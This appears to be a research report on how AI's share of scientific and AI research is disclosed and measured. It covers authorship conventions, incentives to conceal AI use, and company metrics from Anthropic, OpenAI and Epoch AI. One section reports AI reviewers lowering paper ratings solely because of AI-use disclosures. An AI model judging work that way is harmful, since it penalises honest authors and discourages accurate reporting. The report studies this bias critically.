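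Often the human and AI contributions can't be separated. *When the noncommutative AM-GM inequality holds* (2026) concerns how large a number *m* can be relative to another, *n*, for an inequality to hold. The author proved a first theorem without AI and showed the proof to GPT-6 Astra, which found a reference that let the author prove the inequality for *m* up to order *n*^(1/3). The model extended this to *n*^(3/8), then almost to *n*^(1/2), but couldn't remove a logarithmic factor. After the author suggested using a special property of the points in the argument, the model found the final proof. The paper's statement credits that proof to GPT-6 Astra, but the model might not have found it without the author's hint.

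Some papers are hard to classify even by whether AI contributed. *Solution of uniform Turán's Tetrahedron Problem* (2026) states that none of its arguments came from AI, but also discloses that ChatGPT-5.6 proved an inequality the authors expected to be true, after which they found their own proof. The paper should be included in a count of papers that used AI in the research, but not in a count of those with AI-generated arguments in the published proof.

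Detailed credits can also be less reliable than they look. In *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)*, Akiyama (2026) describes a project directed by a person and led by language models. Akiyama names the models responsible for each phase but cautions that nobody has verified which model produced each lemma.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether to name the models. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, recommends disclosing what AI did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising a product. Forecasters would still learn which tasks AI did, which matters most, but they would lose evidence about which generation of models could do them. In Enomoto's project, GPT-5.4 supplied terminology and a link to earlier work, while GPT-5.6 Sol proved several of the main results. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled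 comparison, but readers couldn't compare the models at all without their names.

None of these statements includes an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Enomoto's comes closest. After leaving academia in 2024, Enomoto worked on mathematics mostly at weekends, and reports that AI made possible a project on a scale that would otherwise have been difficult. This suggests that AI had a large effect on one person's output.

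### Who appears as the author

Author lists are easier to count than statements, but people who publish AI-generated results follow several conventions for authorship. OpenAI lists the company as the author, as it did on its paper about the unit distance problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Computational Complexity that the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to name only the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. When OpenAI released ten further results, it argued more broadly that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about. The company still takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

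Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. A reader's comment on the Computational Complexity post cites Anthropic's own disproof of the unit distance conjecture as an example. Anthropic's reasoning is presumably similar to OpenAI's, except that it credits the model rather than the company that built it.

In *What does generative AI mean for science?*, Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report that four physicists added Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author of their February 2026 physics paper "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. The physicists felt that the model had made the key breakthrough, but arXiv doesn't accept language models as authors. Middleton and colleagues add that Weil had recruited the physicists with the aim of producing the first paper co-authored by AI, so the byline was partly promotional.

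The Leiden Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for people. It grew out of a 2025 conference, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration argues that mathematicians judge merit by attributing each result to specific people who answer for its correctness, and that AI can obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. It says authors should disclose AI's part in the text of the paper rather than in the byline.

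In *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris, a member of the group that wrote the declaration, defends it and calls its position on authorship a political statement, not something that follows from the concept of an author. Some mathematicians declined to sign because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes be an author. The convention could therefore change, which would change the number of AI authors.

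A search for AI authors would find Anthropic's paper but miss OpenAI's, the physics paper and the paper on associativity, although the authors or companies credit AI with the main idea in all four. The byline can even depend on when a company releases its model. Computational Complexity accepts OpenAI as the author of work by an unreleased model, but argues that a model becomes a tool once the public can use it, so outside researchers who use it needn't list the company as an author.

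## Why authors under-report AI use and some over-report it

An author who has used AI can describe the use in full, describe it vaguely or leave it out. Some authors hide it, while others don't know the disclosure rule or have forgotten how they used AI. A few have reason to exaggerate.

### Weighing disclosure against silence

Disclosing AI use is costly if readers or reviewers think less of a paper because of it. Silence is costly only if somebody finds out. Leaving conscience aside, an author gains from silence when:

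cost of disclosing > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models how people who post on platforms such as YouTube decide whether to disclose AI use. In the model, viewers value work less if it has an AI label. If the platform catches a creator who left the label off, viewers trust the creator less and the platform imposes a penalty. Scientific authors face similar risks, because reviewers may value work less if it discloses AI use, and authors caught hiding it may lose reviewers' trust and have their papers rejected or retracted.

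Suppose an accepted paper is worth 100 points to its author. The table compares two uses of AI, with invented but plausible numbers.

| | AI polished the text | An agent ran the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of disclosing | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of being caught if silent | 5% | 1% |
| Cost of being caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected cost of silence | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cheaper choice | Disclose | Stay silent |

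The 10 is a drop of ten percentage points in the chance of acceptance, and the 300 is the loss of the paper plus damage to the author's reputation equal to losing two more papers. AI-polished text is easier to detect because it contains marker words, whereas an experiment run by an agent can look just like one run by a person. A purely self-interested author would therefore disclose the polishing, which is trivial, and hide the agent's experiment, which is important.

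The agent is better off disclosing once the chance of being caught exceeds 3.3%. If the chance stays at 1%, the sanction would have to outweigh the value of ten accepted papers to make disclosure the better choice. Disclosure is also better if the penalty for it falls below 3 points or if it brings some benefit. One benefit, Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest, is that a statement made in advance can help defend an author whose writing an AI-text detector wrongly flags.

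Enforcement today is probably too weak to change authors' decisions about disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that disclosure rates in He and Bu's study did not differ significantly between journals with and without a disclosure policy. We would expect this if nobody checks, although 76 disclosures are too few to reveal a modest effect.

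*The Disclosure Tax*, an essay about mathematicians, makes the same comparison without numbers. Nobody rewards authors for disclosing AI use, but a sceptical referee may hold it against them, so the essay calls saying nothing the "locally rational move". It finds that mathematicians fear a reader will hear "AI helped to carry out the argument" and conclude that AI had the ideas. They aren't afraid that readers will doubt the proof.

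### How large the penalty is

In 13 experiments with thousands of participants, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less (*Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, 2025). According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), they tested the explanation that disclosure makes the work seem less legitimate. Trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use.

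*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) summarises an experiment that is closer to research, in which Niszczota and Conway (2023) asked 402 people in the United States about a researcher who delegated parts of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected less accurate results. The comparison is good because the researcher handed over work in both cases. But the participants were laypeople, and attitudes may have changed since 2023.

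The penalty also seems to grow with AI's role. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which readers discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. It also cites Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that the label "AI-generated" is most damaging when people take it to mean full automation. The mathematicians' fear of being misread therefore has some basis.

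In a November 2026 study, Leysen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers penalise disclosure. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the AI-use statement. The new statements ranged from no AI use, through help with writing, code and research, to an agent that planned and ran the experiments while the authors reviewed each step, and finally to AI having done everything. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews, rating the papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The researchers compared ratings of the same paper under different statements, so any difference beyond the noise of repeated reviewing must come from the statement.

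They also simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer picks the best 27.4% of papers, the share that ICLR accepted in 2026. They added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time and counted how often the reviewer then rejected that paper. They then subtracted the rejections that a second review would have caused even without the statement.

The table shows the change in average rating compared with a statement of no AI use, when the reviewers gave a rating without writing a review first. Jev is a model that returns probabilities instead of text, and its row uses the rating to which it gave the highest probability.

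| AI reviewer | AI helped with writing | Agent ran the experiments | AI did everything | Extra rejections from the agent statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 | 16 percentage points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 | 18 percentage points |
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 | 13 percentage points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 | Not significant |
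| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 | Not significant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 | Not significant |

All six reviewers significantly penalised papers in which AI did everything, but only Argon, Sonnet and Jev significantly penalised the agent. Help with writing, code or research made no significant difference, though the researchers tested help with code and research on only four of the reviewers.

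Sonnet lowered its rating for 20 of the 150 papers, raised it for two, and left the other 128 unchanged, so the average drop was only 0.19 on a ten-point scale. Because the scale has so few steps, a one-step drop can easily move a paper near the cut-off below it.

The effect was smaller when the reviewers had to write a review before giving a rating. Argon's extra rejections fell from 16 to 8 percentage points, and Sonnet's fell to 10, which was no longer significant. Perhaps writing about the paper's content reduces the statement's influence on the rating.

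The study has several limits. It used one wording for each level of AI use, and the agent statement was blunter than most real ones. Of the statements that reported AI use, only the "AI did everything" one didn't have the authors accept responsibility, which may explain part of its penalty. Real conferences also combine several reviews. Most importantly, Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. A 10-point penalty is therefore plausible where an AI reviewer strongly affects the decision, but it is a guess in other cases.

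Leysen and colleagues argue that if experiments run by an agent deserve more suspicion, reviewers should check the code and data. These reviewers checked nothing and lowered their ratings because of the disclosure alone. Even if the penalty were fair, it would give authors a reason not to disclose their AI use.

### When disclosure does no harm

Some experiments find no penalty. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed abstracts of machine-learning papers to 69 readers with a background in the field. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one edited by a language model, and one generated by the model from the full paper. About half the readers knew which version they were reading. The others had to guess and did no better than chance. The table shows readers' average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

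| Version | Readers who had to guess | Readers who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Generated by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

When readers then saw all three versions together, 55% of those who knew the source preferred the edited one. Those who didn't know the source had no significant preference.

Akpinar and colleagues suggest that transparency itself may increase trust. But the survey asked the guessing group how likely it was that AI had been involved, so the experiment compares readers who were told about AI use with readers who were prompted to suspect it. Without that prompt, readers may never suspect an author who says nothing. The label also barely raised trust in the generated abstracts, which were the most trusted version without it and the least trusted with it. With so few readers this could be chance, but it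 fits the other evidence that people accept AI editing more readily than AI authorship.

The comparison with suspicion may become more realistic over time. Readers in the guessing group suspected AI involvement even in human-written abstracts. If readers suspect every paper, an author gains less by not disclosing AI use.

Leysen and colleagues cite two studies of AI-generated text rather than disclosure. Hazra and colleagues (2026) found that decisions to accept scientific abstracts didn't depend on whether AI had generated them. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found that human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers with detectable AI text, but not to strong ones. Overall, the evidence suggests that admitting to help with wording does researchers little harm in machine learning, but admitting that an agent did the research can hurt them considerably.

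### Confusion and habit

Fear of a penalty can't explain all the missing disclosures. *Secret Use of Large Language Models* (2024), which includes an experiment with 300 users, distinguishes passive non-disclosure, where people don't mention their AI use but would be honest if asked, from active concealment, where they hide it even when asked. A direct question would therefore reveal only the passive cases.

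Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. Oxford University Press's 2026 survey of about 2,600 researchers suggests that many cases are passive, with 74% unclear about what to disclose. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that, of 1,119 respondents who had published a journal article in the previous year, 42% said the journal had asked whether they used AI, 40% said it had not and 18% weren't sure. According to Heaton, only 36% of researchers keep records of their AI use, so many who want to comply have to rely on memory.

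Respondents also feared disclosure, with 44% worried that it would harm how others see their work. One wrote, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable", and explained that they were unsure what to disclose. Unclear rules can therefore lead to deliberate concealment as well as honest omissions.

Yusuf, Mouas and Al-khresheh (2025) surveyed 777 researchers about why people don't disclose AI use. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary, possible reasons include researchers deciding for themselves that a use was appropriate, and AI use having become normal. Either can apply without fear of being penalised. Both also make honesty a weak safeguard, because an author who sees nothing unusual in what they did won't feel that silence is dishonest.

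The Oxford survey's analysts sorted researchers into five profiles. The "carefree casuals" are less likely to record their AI use and are more common among late-career researchers. The "frustrated trailblazers" have benefited most from AI and worry most about the paperwork of disclosing its use. They are the bigger problem for forecasters, because they probably also have the most AI use to report.

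Disclosure is also a group decision. If each author of a paper had an independent 10% chance of prompting a disclosure, 34% of four-author papers would have one. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, tested this model on economics working papers and rejected it. AI disclosures were more common in single-author papers than in team papers, though the difference vanished in comparisons between papers by the same economist. One explanation may be that whoever writes the acknowledgements decides for everyone, and may not know whether the others used AI.

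### Vague, copied and exaggerated statements

Authors can disclose AI use and still under-report it. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 ICLR 2027 submissions and found that most present AI as "assisting" or "helping" the authors. That description is true even of an agent that ran nearly every experiment. In another statement, AI helped with "writing this paper", which might mean correcting the grammar or doing much of the research. Authors who use vague wording avoid most of the penalty, and a conference would struggle to prove that they broke a rule.

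Copied statements can also over-report AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one such statement in 95 ICLR 2026 submissions. They use the term "performative disclosures" for statements like this, which seem intended to satisfy a policy without informing anyone. Some of those authors may not have used AI to polish their text. Pasting in a harmless sentence is quicker than working out whether a rule applies, and admitting to polishing is safer than denying AI use and risking contradiction by a detector. None of the 160 statements from ICLR 2027 reports that the authors used no AI. Non-users are probably rare at a machine-learning conference, but a few may have reported polishing because it seemed safer.

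Disclosing AI use sometimes brings a reward. An OpenAI employee recruited four physicists partly to produce the first paper with an AI co-author, and Agents4Science required a substantial AI contribution from every submission. An author submitting there who was unsure whether AI had done 45% or 55% of the work had a reason to choose the higher figure. Start-ups that sell AI research tools have a similar motive when they publish papers their tools produced.

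Such exaggerations are probably a tiny share of all statements, but they are concentrated in the category that interests forecasters most. Suppose that AI did nearly all the work on five of 1,000 papers. One of those five research teams says so, and four teams from the other 995 papers falsely claim the same. A count of these statements would find five fully automated papers, which is the right total, but four of them would be misclassified. Anyone who studied those five papers to learn what AI can do alone would be badly misled.

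### Why AI companies advertise automation and hide the details

A company that sells AI models benefits if customers, investors and job applicants believe that researchers rely on its models, and it can create that impression without falsifying anything. Liao and two colleagues, all affiliated with OpenAI, studied the ChatGPT messages of scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who have signed up for such a plan are likely to expect this. The study also includes less flattering results. On average, scientists followed up on the AI system's output after about a third of their requests, for example to have it checked or revised. The greater risk of bias comes from the company's choice of which studies to run and release.

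AI companies have reasons to withhold details of how they use AI in research. A list of the tasks that agents complete unsupervised, the computing power they use and the points at which they fail would show competitors where to invest, and might reveal the abilities of unreleased models. Evidence of rapid automation could attract regulators, and at Anthropic it bears on a threshold in the company's safety policy. Any of these reasons could explain why Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though outsiders can't tell which.

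These incentives encourage companies to publish impressive totals, such as a share of code or a number of agent hours, without the information needed to interpret them. A company may also wait to publish a measure until the number looks good, and may stop publishing it if progress stalls or becomes commercially sensitive, so the end of a series doesn't necessarily mean that nothing was happening. Researchers at these companies may also leave agents out of their papers' AI-use statements, because an accurate statement would describe an internal tool.

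### What this means for a forecaster

The cost model predicts that the most substantial uses of AI will be the most under-reported, because they carry the largest penalty and leave the fewest traces. Suppose AI polished the text of 60 papers and an agent ran the experiments for 20. If half the authors disclose the polishing but only a tenth disclose the agent, the record will contain 30 cases of polishing and two of agent-run experiments. Polishing will then look 15 times as common as agent-run experiments, when it was only three times as common.

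Some evidence goes against this prediction. About four in five of the economics disclosures that Fourie could assess describe work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, and most AI-use statements in De Bie's mathematics sample describe help with the mathematics. This is possibly because authors post working papers and preprints without a reviewer's approval, so disclosing AI use is less risky. They may also think that polishing isn't worth mentioning.

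ICLR papers do face reviewers, yet their authors have begun to report more substantial uses. Leysen and colleagues classified the 160 statements from 2027 by the most that AI did:

- 61 report help with the text and related tasks, such as literature search and figures.
- 37 report help with code.
- 37 report help with the research, such as ideas or analysis.
- 24 report that AI did some research work largely on its own.
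- One reports AI only as part of the paper's method.

A year earlier, only 16% of ICLR statements mentioned code. Better agents probably explain part of the change, but ICLR also made the section mandatory and listed the tasks that authors should report. Authors may be more willing to admit substantial use when it is on the list. The 24 agent cases are probably still an undercount, because the researchers gave each vague statement the lowest level it could mean.

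Authors' willingness to disclose AI use also changes with norms. *The Disclosure Tax* describes a coordination problem in which disclosure would be as routine as citing software if everyone did it, but authors who disclose early are penalised. Leysen and colleagues note that if every paper disclosed AI use and lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same. Their reviewers penalised some papers more than others, so universal disclosure might not remove the problem entirely. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites evidence that readers start to distrust AI-written content when they believe they are surrounded by a mix of AI-generated and human-written content. The penalty may therefore be largest midway through the adoption of AI, when forecasters most need accurate reports.

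Disclosing AI use may already have fewer drawbacks in some fields. Fourie found that the share of economics working papers disclosing AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five between July and October 2026. Kretschmer urges researchers in the mathematical sciences to treat disclosure as an integral part of research instead of an extra chore. If researchers heed such appeals, disclosures will rise faster than use.

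People may also stop mentioning a use of AI once it seems normal, as the survey by Yusuf and colleagues suggests. Enforcement may weaken too. Wu and colleagues model a platform that maximises profit from viewers, and its best policy moves from strict deterrence towards deregulation as AI improves. Journals don't have that profit motive, but ACM has already stopped requiring authors to disclose help with writing. Reports of a particular use could therefore rise as the stigma fades and then fall as the use becomes routine.

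## What AI companies measure about AI's share of their own research

Papers would miss most of the research behind the leading AI systems even if every author fully disclosed AI use, because the companies that do this research publish little of it. OpenAI says the goal of much of its research is to build an improvement into one of its core models. A successful project there can end up in the code for the next training run, with no author list, contributor roles or AI-use statement.

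Papers also give a poor picture of daily work. Toner and colleagues divide technical staff at AI companies roughly into research scientists, who choose hypotheses and design experiments, and research engineers, who write the code, stop experiments from crashing and make training more efficient. Authors rarely have a reason to describe how an engineer fixed a failing training run, yet AI appeared to help most with engineering in 2025. Staff also often use new models before the public can, so papers by outside researchers lag behind what AI does inside the companies.

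The companies could measure this work from records they already keep, such as code repositories, payrolls, computing bills and usage logs (automatic records of what people asked an AI system to do and what it did). Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to release. Some governments had passed transparency laws for AI companies by January 2026, but, according to Toner and colleagues, these laws did not focus on research automation.

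### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues proposed their 14 metrics in March 2026. Some are benchmarks, and others concern how well people oversee AI systems. Seven would help show how much of a company's research AI does in practice.

The easiest measure is a staff survey. A company could ask its researchers how much faster AI makes them at each type of task, how many hours a week it saves them, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. The answers are subjective, and people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. They may also stop thinking of a task as part of their job after AI takes it over, so the survey would miss the most complete automation.

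Software could instead record how researchers spend their time, with an AI system classifying what is on their screens. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift from doing research tasks to instructing AI and reviewing its output as strong evidence of automation. However, time use also changes when a company changes its priorities, and the software can't record time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home. It also doesn't measure effort, and an hour of checking AI-written code may be more tiring than an hour of writing code.

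A third possible measure is AI's part in major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams, or when to release a model. After each decision, staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Unlike most records of AI use, this would cover AI's influence on the direction of the research. But researchers might understate AI's part to protect their reputations, and AI could be heavily involved in decisions that turn out badly. Chan and colleagues also consider this information highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy.

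Headcount is much less secret, and outsiders can estimate it partly from LinkedIn. A fall in the number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced some of them, or that the company has lost funding. Headcount could stay high or rise until automation is nearly complete. While AI can do only part of the work, it makes the people who do the rest more valuable, so a company has reason to hire more of them.

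Data on how a company divides its computing power would show how much it uses to run AI for its own staff, compared with training models or serving customers. A rising internal share would suggest more automation. But the share could fall even as staff use AI more, if the models come to need less computing power. Security rules can also change the division. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Within a week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. A forecaster who saw only the change in allocation might have looked for the cause in how the research was done.

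Capital share is the percentage of AI R&D spending that goes to computing. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 75%. If AI lets it do the same research with half the staff, the share rises to 86%. The share also rises to 86% if the company automates nothing, keeps all its staff and doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model.

Finally, a company could list which actions its AI systems may take without a person's approval. This list would be relatively simple to compile and would give direct evidence of how much autonomy the company permits. It wouldn't show how much autonomy the systems have in practice, since staff might still check every action or rarely let the systems act alone.

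Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics to offset their weaknesses. In the capital-share example, if headcount fell and the remaining researchers spent more of their day reviewing AI output, automation would be the more likely of the two explanations.

Toner and colleagues group their indicators into measures of general AI ability, benchmarks for AI R&D tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. They suggest counting the improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. This has an advantage over most of the metrics above because it counts advances instead of hours, dollars or lines of code. A company could list the changes that improved its latest model and ask, for each one, whether a person or an AI would be first author of a paper about it. Somebody would still have to assign the credit, and the mathematics papers show how hard it can be to separate a person's contribution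 from a model's.

Much of the evidence is still anecdotal. One researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. An employee of an AI company described using internal tools to generate about 1,000 environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. These accounts are useful evidence that the companies do use AI heavily, but they can't show how common such successes are. METR (2026), in a July note on measuring AI's research ability, warns that people tend to report the cases that went well.

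### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

A claim that AI does half of AI research means little without a list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI published a first attempt at such a list in June 2026, modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs that economists use to study automation. O\*NET lists only 15 tasks for the job closest to AI researcher. One of them is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

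Epoch AI's list has more than 60 tasks in six phases:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
- **Build:** code and datasets
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- **Analyze:** experiments, models, their deployment and other people's work
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions

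Each phase has subcategories. The *Run* phase, for example, covers monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also gave more detail on tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people seem to disagree about them.

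Every task has a rating on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale, and monitoring a training run shows how to apply it. This task involves watching the run, catching problems as they emerge and fixing them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This work would normally have taken a person two or three days.

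That incident deserves a 4 because Claude completed most of the task from a high-level request. But the company selected this success, and it covers only the repair. For catching problems, Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks. If they fail one check in five, a person still has to watch closely, so a 3 seems right for monitoring as a whole. The same agents fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), so that work might rate only a 2, even though both jobs are engineering.

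Epoch AI hopes people can eventually combine such ratings into a number to track over time. A simple average would be hard to interpret, because an average of 3 could mean AI collaborates on every task, or that it does half of them alone and barely helps with the others. Counting the tasks AI leads is clearer, but it gives deciding between research directions the same weight as formatting a chart.

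Anthropic now weights tasks by the human working time they take. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means almost the same as Epoch AI's level 4. Claude itself gave some of the ratings.

When an index weights tasks by time, the result depends on which year's times it uses. In the arithmetic project, AI leads only the coding. Without AI, coding took three of the researcher's seven weeks of labour, so AI leads 43% of the work if those times set the weights. With AI, coding takes half a week out of three and a half, which lowers the share to 14%. If a company keeps updating the weights, tasks will count for less as AI speeds them up, and the index could stall while automation continues. Fixed weights avoid this but become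 outdated as new kinds of work appear.

The list also describes research as people do it. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo summarising key results, which AI systems may not need to do if they can share information in other ways. Such a task could keep a low rating indefinitely without slowing research. More seriously, future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would then leave out most of what mattered.

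### Anthropic's figures

The table lists the main measures of AI's part in Anthropic's work from *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which appears in two rows, was Anthropic's best model that spring.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of merged code, May 2026 | Lines attributed to Claude | All lines merged into production | The company's attribution system |
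| 8 times as much code per engineer | Lines merged per day by a typical engineer, second quarter of 2026 | The same measure for 2024 | No judgement, only a count |
| About 4 times the output, March 2026 | Estimated output with Mythos Preview | Estimated output without any AI model | 130 research staff, about themselves |
| 76% success on the most open-ended tasks, May 2026 | Coding sessions where Claude clearly succeeded without correction | All sessions with tasks of that kind | A Claude model |
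| 64% better next steps, April 2026 | Moments where Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice | 129 moments just before a researcher took a detour | A Claude model that saw how the session ended |

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits, in percent, before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Company leaders have put the current share at 90% or more, but their figure also counts scripts and experimental code. This broader count may be better for measuring research, since an experiment's code can matter a great deal even if it never becomes part of a product.

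Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold increase. It compares current output with 2021–2025 in the introduction, but compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in the main text. The 2024 baseline is safer to quote. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline and should lower the multiple. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, eight times the 2024 figure would be only 6.7 times the five-year average.

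The two code figures can also be checked against each other. If a typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much as the engineer merged in 2024. Much of that remainder probably isn't handwritten, since it seems unlikely that engineers now type 60% more code by hand, especially when one employee reports having written none for about five months. Anthropic says that its attribution system has gaps and that the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include auto-generated code. This calculation is rough, because the 80% covers the whole company and the eightfold increase describes a typical engineer, but it suggests that people write considerably less than 20% of the code.

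None of this measures the code's value. Redwood Research has argued that even if AI writes 90% of the code, productivity could rise much less than that share suggests, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all of them agree.

### How far to trust the staff poll

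Anthropic asked the 130 people in its March poll, who came from across its research teams, to compare their output when using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition matters because staff also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting this as four years of labour saved would be misleading, because the company would probably never have spent four years on it.

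METR (2026) tried to separate these effects in its own May 2026 survey by asking about both speed and value. Speed is the difference in how long tasks take, and value is how much the work would be worth to respondents, their team or their managers. A researcher who uses AI to make 50 charts in an hour instead of five is ten times as fast at making charts, but the extra 45 may be worth very little.

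Even a well-defined survey question can get inaccurate answers. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used an earlier Anthropic survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. Redwood Research also doubts the fourfold estimate, and thinks credible measurements of uplift inside companies would be difficult but feasible.

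The poll is therefore decent evidence that research staff find AI very useful, but weak evidence for the median of four itself. A later median of five wouldn't be good evidence of a 25% improvement unless the company asked similar people the same question.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

Anthropic's most interesting measure is its test of next steps, because it concerns research judgement. The company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose an unhelpful direction but later recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

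Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researchers 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, the sampling error on the 64% is about eight percentage points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly. It ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. Suppose every decision resembled one set or the other, and a fraction *p* of them were detours. Claude would make the better choice in this share of all decisions:

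0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This exceeds one-half only if *p* is more than about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in over two-thirds of their decisions for Claude to be the better guide overall. This is only an illustration, because most real decisions probably fall between the two sets, but it shows how much the result depends on which moments the company selected.

The second set also tested whether the judge favoured suggestions from models like itself. A judge that always preferred Claude's suggestions would have preferred them there too, so the 20% is reassuring. But the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion. In the first set, the judge compared an untested idea with one that had failed, and in the second with one that had worked. This hindsight may explain some of the gap between 64% and 20%. It affects all the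 models in the same way, so the test is still useful for comparing them, and Anthropic presents it mainly for that purpose.

Claude does much better when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-times figure as a speed-up in real training, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was.

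The success rate for coding sessions covers real work. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate rose from 26% to 76% in six months. However, a session could count as a success despite a mistake that nobody noticed at the time. The rate can also shift because the mix of tasks changes as people learn what to hand over to Claude.

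### OpenAI's figures

In September 2026, OpenAI published its first detailed account of AI's role in its research. Most of the figures are about coding agents, mainly OpenAI's own product, Codex. A token is a chunk of text about as long as a short word, and API prices are what outside developers pay to use the company's models.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
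| 3.1 agent-workdays, mid-August | Total hours that agents ran, divided by eight | Workdays of human labour in the research organisation | No judgement, only a count |
| More than $600 a day, mid-August | Value of the median researcher's AI use at API prices | One day | No judgement, only a count |
| A "minimal fraction" for high-level planning, January to August | Output tokens that agents spent on high-level planning | All output tokens from researchers' coding agents | OpenAI, which does not explain how it sorted them |
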